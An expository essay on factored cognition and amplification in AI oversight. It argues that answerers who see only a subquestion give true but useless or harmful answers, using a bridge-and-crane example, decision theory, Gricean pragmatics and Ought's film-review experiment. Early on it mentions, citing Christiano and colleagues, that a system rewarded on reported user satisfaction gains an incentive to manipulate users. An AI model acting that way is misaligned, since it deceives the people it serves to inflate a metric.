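# Lost purpose and success criteria in delegated subquestions

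## Why subquestions are written to stand alone

A delegated subquestion is a question that one person or model asks another in order to answer a larger one. People often delegate this way, as when a minister asks an economist for a forecast or an editor asks a researcher for a date. In AI safety, several proposals for overseeing AI systems break a hard question into many small ones, give each to a separate person or model, and combine the replies. The asker is whoever poses a subquestion and will use the reply, and the answerer is whoever receives the subquestion. In the strictest versions of these proposals, the answerer sees only the subquestion. The answerer can then give a true answer that is no use to the asker, because the answerer doesn't know why the asker wanted it.

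The case for splitting questions starts from how developers train AI systems. Training needs a signal of how well the system is doing, and in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. But no single person can judge whether a proposed economic policy or the security of a large computer network is good. The three researchers call such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting for results takes too long (for a public transit system, they expect a ten-year delay for each new data point). Rewarding something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, gives a system an incentive to manipulate users to raise the number.

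Much smaller decisions raise the same difficulty. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes a person choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery who wants help from someone better informed but has no clear metric for whether the help was good. The example comes from Ought, a non-profit research group that did much of the practical work on splitting questions.

Splitting avoids this problem by giving people pieces small enough to judge. Someone who cannot assess a whole transit plan may still be able to assess a cost estimate for one tunnel. In the talk *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller (2018) added a safety argument that if people endorse every reasoning step, any bad outcome must arise through a chain of endorsed steps. He thought this was far from a guarantee of safety, but a better starting point than a system whose reasoning nobody supervised.

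### Factored cognition, amplification and HCH

Factored cognition is the general term for schemes that divide a complex thinking task into many small, mostly independent ones. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes at a computer to work on a problem, with the help of up to 100 assistants. Each assistant is just as able and also limited to fifteen minutes, but works so fast that the replies arrive immediately. This arrangement is called one-step amplification. If each assistant gets 100 assistants in turn, the person at the top has 10,100 helpers, none of whom has thought for more than fifteen minutes.

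Paul Christiano had already described the limiting case in 2016. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine replies exactly as the person would if they had the machine too. So the person consults a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but he offered it as his most precise specification of a person's considered judgment, and said it had plenty of problems.

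Amplification is the version that could be run in practice. Christiano and his co-authors write *H* for a human expert and *X* for the model in training. *H* receives a question *Q* and thinks of a subquestion *Q*₁ that would help. A copy of *X* returns an answer *A*₁. After a fixed number of subquestions, *H* reads the subanswers and writes a final answer *A*. *X* then trains on the pair (*Q*, *A*), which makes it a slightly better assistant, so *H* can give slightly better answers in the next round of training. A second model learns to imitate *H*'s part so that the expert does not have to work through every example.

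Their worked example compares two designs for a transit system. Cut down, the tree looks like this:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - How useful is each design?
    - How many people could each one carry, and how many would ride it?
  - What would each design cost in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - What would maintenance cost over the years?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

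Copies of *X* answer the subquestions, and *H* makes the final choice. That choice requires value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept, that no outside measure settles. Christiano and colleagues write that what makes an answer good "is only implicit in how a human decides to combine the answers".

This matters a great deal for the lower lines, because *H* applies the standard after the cost estimate arrives, while the copy of *X* that produced the estimate had only the subquestion's wording. The hope expressed in the paper is that *X* will learn *H*'s value judgments during training, and it might for preferences that hold across many questions. Training cannot help when two askers send the same words for different reasons, because *X* receives the same input in both cases.

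### What Ought meant by "self-contained"

Ought, which in 2018 had programmers pass problems along in ten-minute relays, called a subtask self-contained if someone could solve it without knowing the broader task. For example, someone working on part of a hard physics problem need not have seen the whole problem or even know that it concerns physics. Ought remarked that in most real collaboration, by contrast, everyone on a team usually knows what the team is trying to solve.

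Some tasks split into subquestions that stand alone without any added context. One of the five toy problems on which Christiano and colleagues tested amplification is to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle has been applied *k* times. A twenty-shuffle question can be split into two ten-shuffle questions, with the second starting from the answer to the first: σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)). Someone answering a ten-shuffle question doesn't need to know about the twenty-shuffle one, because the question they were given fully determines the one right answer. The other four problems are of the same sort, and a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a human. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

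In his talk, Stuhlmüller applies the requirement to human reasoning. Each question gets a workspace, and a different person works in each one for perhaps fifteen minutes. They can take notes, ask further subquestions, or reply. They receive information only through the question and the answers to its subquestions, so nobody builds up an understanding of the project that isn't written down.

That record was much of what the researchers wanted, because they hoped to train models on human reasoning. The only concrete way Ought knew to get the data was to have people take explicit actions in narrow contexts and write them down. Short tasks also make the data easier to collect, since an experimenter can get thousands of ten-minute samples of someone's work far more easily than a handful of ten-year ones. In the toy experiments, the model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that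 stood in for the human, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Realistic tasks are expected to need many more calls.

Writing subquestions to stand alone also has practical advantages. If the same subquestion is asked twice, software can reuse the first person's work instead of having a second person repeat it. Adding a sentence about the asker's reasons would prevent many of these matches. Small pieces are also easier to check. Ought (2020) could show a judge a single step of an argument about a film review while hiding the other steps. Questions that don't depend on one another can also be asked at the same time, as in Ought's *Answering subquestions*, a chapter of its programming tutorial. This is a convenience, since amplification works just as well when the copies run one after another.

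CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, still teaches this idea in its textbook with the example of summarising a book. Each summariser takes a chapter, or a page of one, and does not need to understand the whole book.

Stuhlmüller was less strict than the rule might suggest. The questions in his examples were a sentence or two long, and he thought this brevity made automation easier and reduced one class of potential security vulnerabilities. But he expected the right amount of detail to be at least slightly more than his examples showed, and he left experiments to determine how much.

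### A definition nobody needed

Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) turned the method into a tutorial for programmers, written when GPT-3 was the model to use. The code in the chapter *Asking subquestions* prompts a language model for two to five subquestions that would help answer a given question. The prompt includes the instruction "Make the questions stand alone", with the explanation that each subquestion should be answerable without the context of the original.

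The sample question is what effect creatine, a common dietary supplement, has on cognition. The model returned five subquestions. The first three are about both creatine and cognition, covering how creatine affects cognition, what the benefits are, and what the side effects are. The last two are just about what creatine is and what cognition is.

The subquestion follows the instruction perfectly. Anyone with a dictionary can answer it, and the answer in Ought's *One-step amplification* reads like a dictionary entry, beginning "the mental action or process of acquiring knowledge". But the subquestion doesn't mention a supplement or studies of one, so an answerer who sees only that line can't know what the answer is for. If the asker is about to read clinical trials, a list of the abilities that researchers test, such as memory and reaction time, would be more useful than any definition. Or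 the asker might be a philosopher who wants to know whether perception counts. The answerer also can't tell how long the answer should be, whether to cite anything, or when to stop.

In the tutorial this did little visible harm. The program gives the model all five subanswers as background and asks it to use them where helpful, so the model can ignore the definition. Its final answer was that studies disagree, with some finding gains in memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect. Without subquestions, the same program had stated flatly that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. The answer with subquestions is more careful, but it comes from a single run, and we can't tell whether the definition affected it. Christiano and colleagues deliberately require only that subanswers help at all, not that they be efficient. A wasted subanswer does little harm when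 it is one of five and the asker can see that it doesn't help.

The instruction also allows a better question, one that includes some of the reason for asking. "Which mental abilities do studies of dietary supplements usually test?" stands alone just as well, and the answerer can infer a good deal about the asker's purpose from it. The instruction only guarantees that the answerer will be able to answer, so the writer of the subquestion has to make sure the answer will be useful to the asker.

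### Purpose, success criteria and the brief

The purpose of a subquestion is the decision or larger question the asker will use the answer for. Its success criteria are whatever makes an answer good enough for that asker: the form, precision, coverage and standard of evidence it needs, and the point at which the answerer can stop. The brief is whatever the asker sends with the subquestion to convey its purpose and criteria, whether half a sentence or several pages. An asker can send criteria without a purpose ("to the nearest ten million, in today's money") or a purpose without criteria ("we have to pick one of two designs"), and a good answerer can often infer some of what is missing from what was sent.

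An answerer can have all the relevant facts about a subject and still not know what the asker needs. Suppose the answerer in the transit example is asked what comparable projects cost to build, and has the final accounts of every railway built in the last fifty years. If the asker is choosing between two designs, only the difference in cost matters. If the asker is deciding how much money the city should borrow, the total matters, along with how far such projects tend to run over budget. The question and the accounts are the same in both cases, so more railway data would not help the answerer tell which decision the asker is making.

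Ought's designs deal well with missing material. Stuhlmüller's workspaces allow pointers, which are references that an answerer can open to see a large object. Someone can therefore ask why the protagonist crashed the car in a novel without pasting the novel into the question. The answerer can read the whole book but still will not know whether the asker wants the character's motive, the author's reason for including the crash, or a view on who was at fault.

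The group was aware of the gap, at least in passing. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes the human answerer's job in one line: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." The same page mentions an answerer who does not know which unit would be most useful and could either ask the asker or check a record of the questions higher in the tree. The unit is a small success criterion missing from a question that otherwise made sense. It is hard to see how an answerer can follow the job description while knowing nothing of the asker's situation. Isolation keeps the tasks short and the records complete, but it also removes information the answerer needs to be helpful.

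If each answerer had to read the whole tree and the reasons behind it, fifteen minutes would not be enough, and the work would be much like the undivided problem that the asker could not handle. A brief somewhere between the subquestion alone and the whole tree may be long enough to make the answer useful and short enough to be worth sending. It is unclear how much of the purpose that brief has to contain, and whether writing and reading it would take as much work as splitting the problem saved.

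## How a true answer can be useless to the person who asked

How much a brief needs to contain depends on what goes wrong without one. Suppose a haulage firm has to get a 40-tonne crane to a building site. The short route crosses an old bridge, and the alternative is a detour that costs 3,000 in fuel and wages. Crossing costs nothing extra if the bridge holds and 50,000 if it doesn't. The firm's planner puts the probability that the bridge will hold at 0.6.

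To get help with this decision, the planner asks a surveyor, "What is the bridge rated for?" She doesn't mention the crane, its weight, the detour or the costs. The surveyor has to decide whether she means the load that the designers calculated or the load that the county allows this week. He also has to decide how precise to be, since a minimum, a weight class or an exact figure would each answer the question. He takes her to mean the design rating, looks it up, and replies, "It is rated above 30 tonnes."

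The reply is true, but the planner needed to know whether the bridge will take 40 tonnes, and she still doesn't. She sends the crane round by the detour, as she would have done without asking.

### What an answer is worth

The linguist Robert van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, uses decision theory to put a number on this. He describes the asker's situation with three things: the actions she can take, the probability *P*(*w*) that she gives to each possible state of the world *w*, and the payoff *U*(*a*, *w*) of each action *a* in each state. The expected payoff of an action, *EU*(*a*), is the average of its payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. The value of an answer *C* is then the expected payoff of the best action after hearing it, minus the expected payoff of the best action before:

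*V*(*C*) = maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *C*) − maxₐ *EU*(*a*)

Before the planner hears anything, crossing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 50,000 = 20,000 and the detour costs 3,000, so she plans to detour. Learning for certain that the bridge will hold is worth 3,000, because she can then cross at no cost. Learning that it won't hold is worth 0, because she detours anyway. She expects the good news with probability 0.6, so finding out has an expected value of 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,800. No question about the bridge could be worth more to her, because no question is worth more than complete knowledge of the facts that matter to the decision.

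"It is rated above 30 tonnes" is worth nothing by this measure, even though it changes what she believes. Suppose a quarter of her 0.4 probability of failure came from the possibility that the rating was 30 tonnes or less. Ruling that out raises the probability that the bridge holds from 0.6 to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Crossing then has an expected cost of about 16,700, still far more than 3,000. Crossing becomes the better choice only if she is more than 94% sure the bridge will hold, so an answer would have to rule out more than nine-tenths of her original probability of failure to change her decision.

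A planner with a 25-tonne crane might have found the same reply very useful.

The formula can also give a negative value for a useful answer. Suppose the planner gives a newer bridge a 0.99 probability of holding and intends to cross it, at an expected cost of 500. If she learns that it won't hold, her best remaining option is the detour, so the value of the answer is −3,000 − (−500) = −2,500. The value is negative because her position is worse than she had thought, even though the answer has saved her from losing 50,000. An older measure from statistics compares the new best action with the old plan, using what she now knows to evaluate both. It gives +47,000 here and can never be negative. Van Rooy notes that the two measures always agree when averaged over all the possible answers to a question. For the newer bridge, both averages are 470.

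### When a true answer does harm

In the old bridge example, suppose the surveyor gives an exact figure of 44 tonnes. He has read the design rating correctly, but last month the county found corrosion in a girder and posted a temporary limit of 20 tonnes. The planner compares 44 with 40 and sends the crane across. She pays 50,000 instead of the 3,000 she would have paid without a reply, so the surveyor's true answer leaves her 47,000 worse off.

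She won't discover this by calculating the formula from her own beliefs. Hearing "44 tonnes" makes her confident that the bridge will hold, so she calculates that the answer was worth 3,000.

The loss seems to conflict with a well-known theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who uses evidence correctly should never expect to do worse by looking at it, provided it is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof is short. Suppose a question has possible answers *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, exactly one of which will come back. Someone who acts without asking has to choose one action to cover every case:

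maxₐ Σₖ *P*(*e*ₖ) *EU*(*a* | *e*ₖ)

Someone who asks can choose the best action for each answer separately:

Σₖ *P*(*e*ₖ) maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *e*ₖ)

The asker can't expect to do worse by getting an answer, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done without it. She expects to do better if at least one possible answer would change what she does.

The theorem holds only if the information costs nothing, asking for it does not affect the bridge, and the asker updates by conditionalisation, which means replacing each of her probabilities with the probability given what she has learned. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, points out that Good's proof covers people who learn things for certain, and extends it to people whose evidence is uncertain. So doubts about the surveyor's reliability would not by themselves invalidate the result.

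The trouble lies in what the planner takes herself to have learned. She did not learn that the bridge will carry 44 tonnes. She learned that a surveyor who knew nothing about the crane replied "44" to a question about the rating. The difference matters if he would have sent the same reply with the sign in place. Here are her original probabilities with that possibility written out:

| State of the bridge | Probability | Will it hold? | The surveyor's reply |
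|---|---|---|---|
| Design rating 44 tonnes, no temporary limit | 0.6 | Yes | "44 tonnes" |
| Design rating 44 tonnes, temporary limit of 20 | 0.1 | No | "44 tonnes" |
| Design rating below 40 tonnes | 0.3 | No | A figure below 40 |

A planner who understands how the surveyor replies will take "44 tonnes" to be consistent with either of the top two rows. The probability that the bridge holds is then 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Crossing has an expected cost of about 7,100, so she detours. Asking has left her no better or worse off, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

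A planner who assumes that the surveyor would have mentioned a temporary limit rules out the middle row and drives over. She saves 3,000 in the top row but loses 47,000 in the middle row, so on average she is 2,900 worse off than if she had never asked (0.6 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 47,000). She expected asking to be worth the full 1,800, because she thought the surveyor's silence would distinguish the top row from the middle one. The theorem is about the value an asker expects given her own beliefs, so it doesn't rule out a loss when she is wrong about how the answerer behaves.

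Careful askers can still be unlucky. If the chance of a temporary limit were only 0.03, with the other 0.37 of the failure probability in the bottom row, even a planner who allowed for the missing warning would be right to cross on hearing "44 tonnes". She would gain 390 on average, though on rare occasions she would lose 47,000. The planner who misreads silence is worse off, because asking and trusting the replies loses her money over time.

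We can also use these numbers to calculate the value of telling the surveyor the question's purpose. If he had known about the crane, he would have replied differently in the top two rows, and the planner would have got the full 1,800. Telling him is therefore worth 1,800 to a cautious planner and 4,700 to a trusting one.

### Why the silence was convincing

The planner's assumption was not foolish. In most conversations it is right, and the philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained why people rely on it. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to contribute whatever the shared purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and set out more specific maxims under four headings:

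- Quality: do not give information that you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice illustrates his maxim of Quantity with someone helping to mend a car. If the mechanic needs four screws, he expects the helper to hand him four, not two or six.

Listeners who expect this of a speaker can learn from what the speaker leaves out. A friend who recommends a restaurant for tonight implies that it is open. Similarly, the planner reasons that a competent surveyor would have mentioned a 20-tonne limit, so there is none.

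Grice's maxim of Quantity is to be "as informative as is required (for the current purposes of the exchange)", but the surveyor doesn't know those purposes. He can follow the maxims of Quality completely by checking the drawings and copying the figure correctly, but he can only guess how to follow those of Quantity and Relation. The planner reads his reply as if he had followed the maxims in all four of Grice's categories.

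Grice points out that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. The linguist Christopher Potts gives an example, adapted from a book by Solan and Tiersma, in his lecture slides *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2* (2007). One person has lost a wallet and asks whether another knows where it is. The other replies that he saw it on the kitchen table earlier. He did, but it is now in his pocket. The surveyor has misled the planner in much the same way, by leaving out the fact that mattered, but without any wish to deceive her, so looking for a motive would not help her detect it.

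Grice also describes speakers who opt out openly, for instance by saying "my lips are sealed". The listener then knows not to read anything into what they leave unsaid. An answerer who sees only the subquestion has in effect opted out of Quantity and Relation, but the asker may not realise it. If she does, she can stop treating silence as evidence, which protects her from the 2,900 loss but doesn't get her the 1,800.

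The surveyor might try to be safe by mentioning everything he knows about the bridge. Grice was unsure whether giving too much information breaks a rule or merely wastes time, but he saw that it could do harm by raising side issues or by leading listeners to assume the extra details were included for a reason. A planner who receives the bridge's repainting history along with its rating may wonder whether the paint affects her crane. Listing everything would also take the surveyor much longer than the fifteen minutes that Ought's designs allow.

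### Questions that don't line up with the decision

Linguists have a formal way to describe the gap between the planner's question and her decision. *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1984) treats a question as a partition of all the ways the world might be into groups that don't overlap, with one group for each complete answer. "Will the bridge hold?" makes two groups, while "What is the design rating?" makes one for every possible rating. A complete answer picks out a single group, and a partial answer rules out at least one.

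The planner's decision also divides the possibilities, into those where she should cross and those where she should detour, but her question divides them differently. It groups a bridge with a rating of 44 together with a bridge that has the same rating and a temporary limit of 20, although she should cross the first and avoid the second. However accurate the surveyor is, a complete answer to the rating question can't tell her which of the two bridges she faces. The question does separate a rating of 35 from a rating of 36, which makes no difference to her.

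Groenendijk and Stokhof also take account of what the questioner already believes. A statement answers a question for a particular person if adding it to her beliefs leaves only one group open. In one of their cases, someone wrongly believes that if one thing is true, then so is another. When she is truthfully told the first, she concludes the second, which is false. In their terms, a true statement has given her an answer, but not a true answer. Similarly, the planner believed that a bridge designed for 44 tonnes would carry 40 tonnes today. When the surveyor correctly reported the design load, the planner wrongly concluded that the bridge would carry 40 tonnes.

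A false statement can also lead someone to a true answer if her mistaken beliefs happen to cancel out the error, though the two linguists don't count this as knowledge. So whether a reply is true doesn't determine whether the asker ends up with a true belief about her real question.

Their standard for comparing answers makes matters worse for the planner. An answer is better if it tells the questioner more about the question, and among equally informative answers they prefer the one with less surplus. By that standard, "44 tonnes" is better than "44 tonnes, but there is a temporary limit of 20", because both settle the design rating and the warning is surplus. This is reasonable if the purpose of a question is to fill a gap in someone's information, but it goes wrong when the question doesn't describe what the person needs to know.

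Van Rooy brought the asker's decision into the theory. One of his examples is "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" If the asker is deciding whether to walk to the station or the palace, and both sell the paper, "at the station" is all she needs. Linguists call this a mention-some answer, since it names one place out of several. A distributor checking which shops stock the paper would ask the same question but need a complete list, or mention-all answer. On the strict partition view, only the complete list would do, although van Rooy notes that Groenendijk and Stokhof elsewhere allowed that some questions might take the mention-some reading.

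In van Rooy's account, listeners choose the interpretation most useful for the asker's decision, so they need some idea of what that decision is. He states this assumption when he discusses how precisely to answer "Where do you live?", since some purposes require only the city and others require the district. The assumption fails when a problem is split into isolated subquestions, unless the answerer can guess the decision from the wording, as some language models try to do.

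Greater knowledge of bridges would not help the surveyor, just as more railway data would not have helped in the transit example. Van Rooy draws on the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that one question is at least as useful as another for every possible decision only if each complete answer to the first also settles the second. If neither question settles the other, each is more useful for some decisions. This is true of the bridge's design rating and current limit, because knowing that one is 44 or that the other is 20 doesn't settle the remaining figure. A planner sending a crane over today needs the current limit, while an engineer working out whether a new girder would reopen the bridge to heavy lorries needs the design rating.

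The surveyor could report both, which would serve the planner and the engineer. But a third person might want to know the bridge's width or its clearance over the river. The only question that serves every possible purpose is van Rooy's "What is the world like?", and nobody can answer it. In practice, the purpose is usually easy to guess. Most people who ask about a bridge's rating want to drive a vehicle across it, so a surveyor with ordinary common sense would probably have mentioned the sign. The risk grows as the asker's purpose becomes less typical, and the odd subquestions that arise deep inside a large problem give an answerer much less to guess from.

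### The questions behind the question

In *Information structure in discourse* (2012, first circulated in 1996), Roberts compares conversation to a game in which the players keep a stack of questions under discussion. They put a question on top of the stack when they accept it, and remove it when they have answered it or decided that they can't. To work out who ate what, for example, they might ask what Hilary ate, and to work that out, whether she ate bagels. A question belongs on the stack only if a complete answer to it would at least partly answer each question below it.

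The result is a tree of questions much like those in factored cognition. In the food example, the links between questions are purely logical. With two people and two kinds of food, four yes-or-no answers establish who ate what, and whoever answers about Hilary and bagels doesn't need to know the larger question. The shuffling problem that Christiano and colleagues used splits just as cleanly.

In another of Roberts's examples, someone wants to know what kinds of seafood John will eat and asks, "Isn't John allergic to clams?" A "yes" helps only because both speakers assume that people don't eat things they are allergic to. If the answer is "no," John still might not eat clams, for example because he keeps kosher. Roberts suggests that the speakers silently fill in a question between the two, about what reasons John would have for not eating clams. Without it, the allergy question is only loosely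 connected to what seafood he will eat.

In the conversations Roberts models, everyone can see the whole stack of questions and knows what the others have agreed to, so anyone who thinks one question doesn't properly serve another can object. The surveyor sees only the question on top. If the planner had written, "I need to know whether it will take a 40-tonne crane tomorrow, so what is it rated for?", he could have told her that the rating wouldn't settle the matter. He was the one person in a position to see that relying on the rating was unsafe, but he didn't know she meant to use it to decide about the crane.

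Seeing the stack can also save work. If someone answers a question further down, Roberts allows the players to drop the questions above it. A surveyor who knows that the crane has to cross tomorrow can reply that it can't cross, instead of looking up the design rating.

### Four kinds of failure

A true answer can be useless to an asker for several reasons, which differ in how easily she could have prevented the problem and in who could have noticed it.

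A true answer can have **the wrong detail, unit, scope or stopping point**. Van Rooy repeats an example from earlier linguists in which Jill is about to step off a plane and a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She says "Helsinki", and the flight attendant is satisfied. If she gives the same answer to a taxi driver as she gets out in the middle of the city, he has reason to worry. A wrong unit can do more damage, because the asker may not notice it. If the surveyor's "44 tons" are American short tons, the bridge is rated for 39.9 metric tonnes, just under the weight of the crane. An answer has the wrong scope if it covers the bridge but not the weak culvert half a mile further on. A surveyor who spends the afternoon listing every bridge in the county, when the planner needed one usable route, has missed the stopping point. The asker can usually prevent these failures without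 explaining why she is asking, by adding a few words to the question, such as "in metric tonnes" or "one route is enough".

**An unmentioned disqualifying fact.** In the case of the temporary limit, adding success criteria to the question is less reliable, because the planner would have to think of the limit before she could ask about it. She could ask for "any restrictions", but that would not cover a bridge that is closed tomorrow for a cycle race. Stating her purpose covers facts that neither of them has listed in advance. If she says "I need to take a 40-tonne crane over it tomorrow", the surveyor can see that both the limit and the cycle race matter.

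A true answer can reinforce a false presupposition. Suppose the planner asks, "Which lane should a 40-tonne crane use on the bridge?" when the bridge cannot carry that weight. The planner takes for granted that the crane can cross, and the surveyor might truthfully reply that the upstream lane has the stronger girders. Roberts separates what a question presupposes from the alternatives it offers as answers. She also describes how, when a speaker takes something for granted and nobody objects, the others carry on as though they had already agreed to it. A direct answer about the lanes therefore leaves the planner surer than before that the crane can cross. An isolated answerer has a fair chance of catching this failure, since anyone who knows the weight limit can spot the assumption in the wording, but he has to challenge the question when he could simply have answered it.

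People sometimes ask about their attempted solution instead of the problem they want to solve, which people who give technical support call the XY problem. Pods' *What is the XY Problem?*, a help page for users of a WordPress plugin, describes how it usually goes. Someone wants to do X and thinks Y would get them there, but they don't know how to do either, so they ask about Y. The helpers are puzzled because Y seems a strange thing to want. After a lot of wasted time, they learn that the person wanted X all along and that Y would never have worked.

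The planner might do this if she sees the 20-tonne sign for herself and decides that the crane needs to be lighter. She asks a mechanic how to remove the counterweight, and he sends her correct instructions. The counterweight weighs 8 tonnes, so after a day's work she has a 32-tonne crane that still can't cross. She needed a way to get a crane to the site, and the detour was open the whole time.

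The most useful reply to her would have been "Take the detour", which doesn't answer the question she asked. Van Rooy notes that a reply can settle a decision without addressing the question, but sets such cases aside. Helpers on a support forum can ask why someone wants to do Y. The strict form of factored cognition doesn't allow that, so even if the mechanic finds the request odd, he can only send the instructions.

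## Why checking answers one at a time misses the fault

A supervisor who checked the mechanic's instructions for removing the counterweight would find nothing wrong with them, because the planner's mistake was to ask for them at all.

A local check compares an answer *a* only with its own subquestion *q*, but the usefulness of the answer also depends on the purpose *p*. Suppose the planner with the crane and the engineer considering a new girder both ask for the bridge's rating, and the surveyor tells them both "44 tonnes". The engineer now has what he needs, while the planner may lose 47,000 by relying on the figure. Because *q* and *a* are identical in both cases, a local check has to give both replies the same verdict, so it will be wrong about usefulness for one of them. A more careful or more expert checker would have the same problem.

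### Who could notice

Here is the planner's problem laid out as a tree, with the replies she gets:

- Should the crane cross the bridge or take the detour?
  - What is the bridge rated for? *44 tonnes.*
  - What does the crane weigh? *40 tonnes.*
  - What would the detour cost? *3,000.*

If a separate checker reviewed each of the three replies, all three replies would pass. A fourth checker could review the planner's conclusion that the crane can cross because 40 is less than 44. Only this checker sees both the purpose and the replies, so she is the one who could find the fault. But the comparison is correct and no reply mentions a temporary limit, so she would have to think of temporary limits unprompted. If she doesn't, every step passes and the crane still falls through the deck.

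The people involved each lack something different:

| Person | What they have | What they would also need |
|---|---|---|
| The surveyor | Access to the bridge's records, including the 20-tonne limit | That a 40-tonne crane will cross tomorrow |
| A checker of the surveyor's reply | The question, the reply and the design drawings | Both the crane and the limit |
| The planner | The crane, the date and the reply | That the county may have posted a limit below the rating |

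The surveyor would be the easiest to help catch the fault, because one sentence from the planner would be enough. The planner would need to know more about bridges, which is why she asked a surveyor. An outside checker is in the worst position to catch it, and seeing the planner's question would help only if they also knew about the limit or thought to look for one.

For other failures, different people are likely to notice the fault. The planner can see without a checker that "above 30 tonnes" doesn't settle whether a 40-tonne crane can cross. With the counterweight, the mechanic might well find the request odd, while the planner is the least likely to question it.

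### Ought's film-review experiment

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment on whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell good arguments from bad ones. For each argument, an Ought staff member read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The staff member had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. They then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and quotations, and a second person who had also read the review added quotations that undermined it.

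Judges saw these arguments in three versions. At depth 0 they saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the argument came in separate steps. Some judges saw one subclaim and its quotations, and others saw the main claim and its subclaims, which they had to assume were true. None of the judges saw the review. Each judge estimated the probability that their claim or subclaim was true.

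At least four people judged each step, and Ought passed the step if a chosen percentile of their probabilities was above a chosen threshold. An argument failed if any of its steps failed. The team wrote arguments about 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps in total, and the judges made 2,722 judgments across all three depths.

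| Version | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1: claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of passed arguments whose claim was true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Rejecting every argument would have given the right verdict about half the time. The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from only two passed claims. Ought's counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 arguments, not 49. At depth 2 the method passed 11 arguments, 10 of them for true claims, but it rejected 14 true claims.

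These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. At depth 2 this meant the first percentile and a threshold of 23%, so in practice the most sceptical judge decided each step. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision at depth 2 drops to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. Ought calls the method brittle and says that the results don't show whether depth 2 is really better than depth 1.

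The mistakes are more informative than the averages. At the 25th percentile, nine arguments for false claims passed, and the team went through them looking for causes. In eight of the nine, the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. (The team also blamed overly complex steps in eight, since an argument could have several causes.)

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its politically charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was excited because of the political statement, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic take on history. The person writing the rebuttal couldn't point out this gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and no quotation could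 show that the subclaims left something out.

The judges of that step could see the main claim, just as the fourth checker could see the planner's decision. So a checker who knows what an answer is for can spot the gap, but may still miss it. The judges also leaned towards belief, with their average probability above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false.

Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one was a college graduate. Ought describes such cases as ones where the claim *S* looks likely given the quotation *q* (*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6) but unlikely given the full text *t* as well (*P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1). Similarly, the surveyor's "44 tonnes" makes a safe crossing look likely until someone adds the county's notice.

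The experiment tests missing context in general. The judges lacked the review and the other steps, and those who judged subclaims also lacked the main claim. No group received the same steps with an explanation of what their judgments were for, so we can't tell from the results how many of the errors came from not knowing the purpose. The claims also weren't a random sample, because Ought had asked the writers for claims that a depth-2 argument would support best.

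### Rewarding the answer or the result

Developers also use checks to train models, and a model trained on a check gets better at passing it. If the surveyor were trained this way, the trainer could reward him for answers that are correct or for answers that help the planner.

If the trainer rewards correctness, a judge compares "44 tonnes" with the drawings and gives it full marks. Mentioning the temporary limit doesn't raise the score, so the surveyor never learns to do it. If the trainer instead rewards help, the surveyor's score is how much better the planner does than she would have done without asking. When the planner assumes there is no current limit unless he mentions one, mentioning any that exists raises that score by an average of 4,700 per question.

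The warning would be worth including even if few askers were like her. Suppose only one in ten is about to drive something heavy over the bridge, and each of the others loses 100 in wasted reading time. On average, the warning then gains 470 per question and loses 90. Rewarding results can thus teach an answerer what people who ask a certain question usually need, even if no one sends a brief, but an asker with unusual needs is still at risk.

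Training the surveyor on results is much slower. When he says "44 tonnes" without having looked for a limit, the crane still gets across safely about six times in seven, and each safe crossing rewards his silence. The trainer has to wait for a failure before correcting him. A judge with the drawings can mark every reply within minutes, whereas judging by results means seeing the whole job through each time.

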